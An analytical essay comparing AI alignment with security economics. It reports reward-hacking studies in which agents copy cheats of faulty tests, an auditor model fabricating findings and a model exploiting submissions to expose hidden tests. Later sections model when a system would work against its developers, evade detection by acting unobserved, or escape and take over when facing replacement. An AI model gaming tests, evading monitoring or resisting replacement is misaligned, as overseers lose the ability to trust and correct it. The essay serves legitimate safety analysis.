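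The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect may therefore depend on how developers train a model. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the invented documents need a lot of adjustment before they work reliably.

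Measuring the training pressures directly might help explain such differences. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and report that it held up in tests on several training set-ups. They aim to find out which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting each bad behaviour after it appears.

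### A gap found once can be copied

Agents can share the work of finding a way to cheat, just as defenders can share the work of making a patch. If one agent needs 10,000 tries to find a gap and 255 others copy it, the average is about 39 tries per agent.

A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and other players later used the same attack to beat several other Go programs.

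Vaid (2026) measured copying between AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

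When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejected cheat still shows them how. A published patch similarly shows attackers where the flaw was. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

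The timing of a warning mattered more. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record did not yet show the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already did.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

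Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and the tasks left no honest way to pass every test. That situation is the most favourable to cheating, because agents that can pass honestly have less reason to copy a cheat.

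### Varying or repairing the test

Everything above assumes that the test stays the same while the optimiser searches. Repairing the test between rounds helps, but the repairs have to outpace the search. If developers make false passes ten times rarer, at one in 100,000, an optimiser with 100,000 tries still has a 63% chance of finding one. To bring that chance below 5%, they would have to make false passes rarer than about one in two million.

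Changing how a test is scored can do more than fixing its faults one at a time. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded alarming findings, the model learned to manufacture them. When they instead scored whether it had identified a planted behaviour, it learned to assert conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. They also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour, to keep false accusations rare.

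Developers can also add a second, hidden test. Suppose it too wrongly passes one option in 10,000, and its faults are unrelated to those of the first. Only one option in 100 million would then wrongly pass both tests, and 100,000 tries would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. That protection weakens if developers discard whatever fails the hidden test and search again, because the hidden test then becomes part of the measure. After 1,000 such searches, the chance of a false pass is back to 63%.

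Vaid recommends that a system accept an agent's work only after it passes hidden tests, though none of the 17 experiments included this step. Keeping the tests hidden may be difficult. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

Varying the tests during training removes narrow cheats, because a trick that works on one test fails on most of the others. But it also favours models that work out what each grader rewards, since that helps on every test. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it dominates even if it was very rare at the start. Developers who vary their tests to remove particular cheats may end up with a model that is better at finding new ones.

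## Which costs still bind an AI system acting as the adversary

A model can find a gap in its test without opposing anybody. Even so, some researchers treat alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as a security problem in which one missed flaw could be fatal. Others reply that security is hard because of attackers, and that a training process isn't an attacker. The economists' question here is which of an attacker's costs an AI system would still face if it became the attacker.

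### Optimisation without an enemy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The security professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input does so is

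10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300.

Testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2291 seconds on average to find a failure, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to find an input that makes it fail.

The philanthropist takes this to mean that the enemy's intelligence is the problem. The security professional answers that the optimisation matters more than the enemy. Anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined, whether or not it means harm. A system that searches may therefore find a defect too rare to turn up by accident.

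The example covers only the effort of a blind search. Understanding the target reduces that effort but does not eliminate it. Finding the cyclic attack on KataGo still took a great deal of computing.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to design systems that depend on fewer assumptions. An "ordinary paranoid" who worries about thieves reading a password file encrypts the file and hides the key, then perhaps encrypts the key and hides another. A better designer makes it matter much less whether anyone reads the file, by storing only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password.

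Yudkowsky applied the same thinking to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. When someone told him that such rapid improvement was unlikely, he replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval. More generally, developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something.

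That rule is easier to follow with passwords than with a general-purpose model. Mozilla searched Firefox for flaws that could hurt its users, and the search was useful for that reason. Developers who want such searches have to control what happens to the results.

### Blocking one bad plan at a time

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes what may happen when developers correct a system one mistake at a time. Suppose the system ranks its plans by a score *U*, and the top plan, *X*, is harmful. The developers add a penalty *P* for plans like *X*, so the system now ranks plans by *U* − *P*. The new top plan is likely to be the one that most resembles *X* without triggering the penalty.

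Arbital describes a hypothetical system with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, giving people heroin becomes an option. The developers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new one. When they ban it from drugging people at all, it considers paying humans to do it. After each correction the system behaves well until it is capable enough to think of the next plan, and eventually it may be too capable for anyone to correct.

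Partial blocking does little against a system that picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose 1,000 harmful plans score higher than the best acceptable one, and the developers block 990 of them. The system will choose the best of the remaining ten. If a criminal knew only one of the 1,000 plans, chosen at random, the same block would stop him 99% of the time.

According to Arbital, the argument applies only if the system keeps searching after a plan is blocked, the possibilities are too varied to list, and the developers cannot specify exactly what they value. Few real tasks allow the kind of check possible in noughts and crosses, where a developer who bans the centre square can examine the other eight and be sure that none of them is the centre under another name.

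*Security Mindset* (2022), by a security professional who writes as elspood, describes yearly tests of one organisation's website. Every year elspood reported the same flaw, which let an attacker type code into a form and have it run in other people's browsers. The organisation responded each time with a more elaborate filter against the latest attack, and elspood got around it. The proper fix was to encode the site's output so that browsers would treat whatever people typed as text. Elspood found general fixes like this for roughly 80% of web vulnerabilities, but still recommends listing known failures, because people often need many examples before they can see the general fix.

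A commenter on Arbital named Paul doubted that AI developers would be so stubborn, because "maximise this, but not in these ways" is such a hopeless design that sensible people would abandon it. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the people who patch today's chatbots know them well enough to write fairly general patches. These objections have some force against the heroin story, in which the developers never question the goal, but less against training with a flawed grader, where the system keeps maximising a score that its developers could not specify properly. KataGo's retraining largely fit the pattern described on Arbital, since most of the later attacks that worked reliably were variants of the one before.

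Elspood drew a much bleaker conclusion, that people should expect an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone by default. One reason was that somebody would find a flaw in almost any substantial program within a year if the reward were a million dollars. That is probably right, and it supports the maxim's logical claim. But a million dollars pays for a lot of searching, so it is weak evidence of what happens when nobody offers the money. Elspood also mentions TJX, a retailer whose share price quickly recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. Software security has had countless failures, and most victims survived them. The bleak conclusion therefore depends on alignment being different, in that nobody would survive the first serious failure. Elspood acknowledged in *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a later exchange about the post, that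 alignment differs from software security in many ways.

### Pope's objection that nobody is attacking

The best-known case against the comparison is Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope thinks machine learning is its own kind of field. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it, but engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance. A model will also usually still work if they double its size and change nothing else.

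He mainly argues that training has no opponent. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers soon move to the other 1%, and the product then blocks almost nothing. But a training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, does not adapt to defeat the technique.

These two figures of 99% measure different things. An attacker can choose from the 1% of attacks that the security product misses, so that gap is enough to get through. In Pope's example, chance determines whether a model turns out well. If developers train ten models this way and the failures are independent, there is about a 90% chance that all ten turn out well. Selection could bring the security problem back, though. If developers train 100 models and keep the one that scores highest on a flawed test, there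 is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is bad, and the flaw may give a bad model the highest score.

Pope accepts that some users attack models after release, but he points out that ChatGPT doesn't itself steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its own rules. He also thinks perfect robustness is unnecessary. Enough pain or starvation could make any human act badly, but nobody concludes from this that all humans have bad values. People try to avoid being tortured, and an AI with good values could likewise try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

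Pope makes one exception for a badly misaligned AI, which would itself be an intelligent opponent and so would call for a security mindset. His answer is to use training methods that don't create such an AI. Yudkowsky wants that too, as Pope acknowledges, but thinks it is much harder.

### Whether the opponent has appeared since

Pope's argument is about the training process. Gradient descent has no intentions, but it searches for whatever scores well. Even if his argument is entirely correct, the resulting model may be able to reason about its developers' methods. A method that works only because the model never thinks about it could fail once the model does.

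In 2023 Pope said that language models showed no sign of pursuing their training objective, and compared them to water, which flows downhill but doesn't dig itself a deeper lake. Højmark and colleagues studied a training run of OpenAI's o3 and found that, late in training, whether the model kept a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader would reward. This is some evidence against Pope's expectation, although a model that seeks a grader's approval isn't necessarily working against its developers.

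The disagreement continued in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares treat strange responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) as a hint of how a smarter AI would behave in new situations. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI's surroundings to select its inputs adversarially.

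This seems too optimistic as a prediction about inputs. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes an arms race in which attackers find a jailbreak, developers patch it and attackers find another, with so little effort that even bloggers can take part. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that attackers can construct inputs that produce results of their choosing, and that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them. But Barnett and colleagues were mainly disputing what jailbreaks reveal about a model's motives, and there they have a better case, because a model that fails when a clever user attacks it has shown a weakness rather than a wish to do harm.

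In March 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that, by several measures, models had become better aligned as they became more capable. He added that developers had seen no very significant scheming or collusion, so they could use models to monitor other models. But dishonesty, reward hacking and robustness to attack remained unsolved, and Barak warned that if models did begin to scheme, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they were. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

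### Seven costs and three adversaries

"AI as the attacker" can mean a criminal who uses AI, a system that games its own test, or a system that works against its developers. Nobody has shown that a system of the third kind really exists, so its column in the table describes what such a system would face.

| Cost | Criminal using AI | System gaming its own test | System working against its developers |
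|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Falling, but the criminal pays | Developers pay for the tries and supply the score | Remains, with little chance to practise |
| Weaponising | Falling | Almost none | Remains |
| Choice of victim | Remains | None | None |
| Profit | Remains, including cashing out | None | None, though it may need resources |
| Detection | Remains | Matters only if somebody inspects the work | Remains, at every step |
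| Penalty for failure | Wasted money, sometimes arrest | Usually just a low score | Potentially correction or shutdown |
| Shared fixes | One patch protects everyone who installs it | One repair changes the test for all later attempts | One correction can reach every copy the developers control |

#### Victims and profit

The two costs that protect most internet users do not apply outside crime. A criminal has to choose victims from millions of people, but a system in training faces only one test, and a system working against its developers already has its target. The developers are therefore like a visibly rich person, whose weakest link is worth looking for.

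The profit condition doesn't bind an AI system either. In training, the developers run the attempts anyway, so a success rate too low for a criminal to make money may be enough. A system working against its developers wouldn't need to sell anything. It might need computing power or access to other machines, but getting them would be another step in the attack, and there is no market price at which the attack stops being worthwhile.

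#### Search and weaponising

In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), Schneier writes that an AI needs rules a computer can process, a goal, and feedback on how well it is doing before it can look for a new hack. He thought the ambiguity of most real systems would protect them in the near term. AI has since learned to exploit real software, where a crash or a working exploit gives clear feedback.

A training environment provides everything on Schneier's list, so searching takes the system little effort there. But nobody gives it a scored practice version of defeating its own developers. A system that wanted to defeat them would have to plan from general knowledge or experiment where somebody might notice. It could still avoid many attempts by understanding its surroundings well, as the attacker in Yudkowsky's example avoids nearly all of them.

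A system gaming its test hardly has to weaponise the weakness it finds, because an answer that wrongly gets full marks is already the exploit. A system working against its developers would have more to do after finding a weakness. For instance, a badly protected password is of little use until it gives access to something that helps with the next step.

#### Detection

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak described how detection changes the contest for people who ask a model for help with something dangerous. They win what he calls the "refusal game" by getting one answer, but in the "detection game" they have to avoid notice with every question.

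The same reversal could apply to a misbehaving model, which would then be easier to catch if it ran at a large scale. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day and works against its developers in one in a million of them, or ten attempts a day. If the developers have an independent 10% chance of noticing each attempt, they have a 65% chance of noticing at least one on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

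This protection would be much weaker against a model that acted only when it had good reason to think nobody could see. The attempts also wouldn't be independent if they all relied on the same blind spot. A system gaming its test faces no penalty for being detected unless the developers look beyond the score, and detection changes its behaviour only if they then change what training rewards.

#### The penalty for failure

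An AI system that fails a task in training usually gets a low score and tries again. A system that fails while working against its developers could face far worse consequences. Someone replying to Barak on the forum LessWrong considers misuse by customers a tiny part of the danger from powerful AI, but values detection because catching a scheming AI red-handed would be useful evidence and might change what organisations do.

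A simple condition can stand in for the profit condition here. Let complete success be worth 1 to the system and failure, followed by correction, be worth 0. Let *v* be the value of carrying on without an attempt, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile only if

*p* > *v*.

If a system could get 30% of what it wants by working normally, a 10% chance of success would not be worth taking. The same is true if waiting would give it a 30% chance later, but then the developers have only postponed the attempt. If they are about to replace the system and it has nothing else to gain, *v* is close to zero and even a 1% chance might be worth taking. The condition assumes that the system weighs its options sensibly, as Herley's assumes criminals do. A system that misjudges *p* may try too early and get caught.

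#### Shared fixes

A patch protects people from criminals only if they can install it. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but can't reliably patch.

Developers who run a model on their own computers can correct it once and replace every copy, without waiting for millions of users to install an update. Barnett and colleagues credit this kind of repeated correction for the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them in later versions, and the models became much easier to control without any single solution to alignment.

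Downloaded or stolen copies won't get the correction. Even replacing every copy helps only if the correction removes the cause of the problem. If it just blocks the last bad plan, every copy may switch to the most similar plan that isn't blocked.

### A success that nobody could undo

Average returns matter less if one success would be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment methods will have to work on the first try, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. In one scenario from Adler's review of their book, the system escapes from its developers' computers and spreads like a virus, after which nobody can unplug it. This is the IRA's version of the maxim, in which the defender always has to be lucky. But success on that scale would take many steps, such as getting out unnoticed, obtaining computing power and overcoming people who resist. If each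 of ten steps worked 90% of the time, the whole plan would work about 35% of the time. At 99% per step it would work about 90% of the time, so the number of steps protects people much less against a system that rarely fails. Lawfare's review says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, so that people can learn from their failures. Barak adds that the damage a hostile AI could do depends on its power relative to the other AI systems around it, and that very large attacks may require disproportionately more resources than small ones. Both arguments depend on the early steps being visible and on somebody acting on them, and a patient system would have reason to wait until its chance of completing every step was high.
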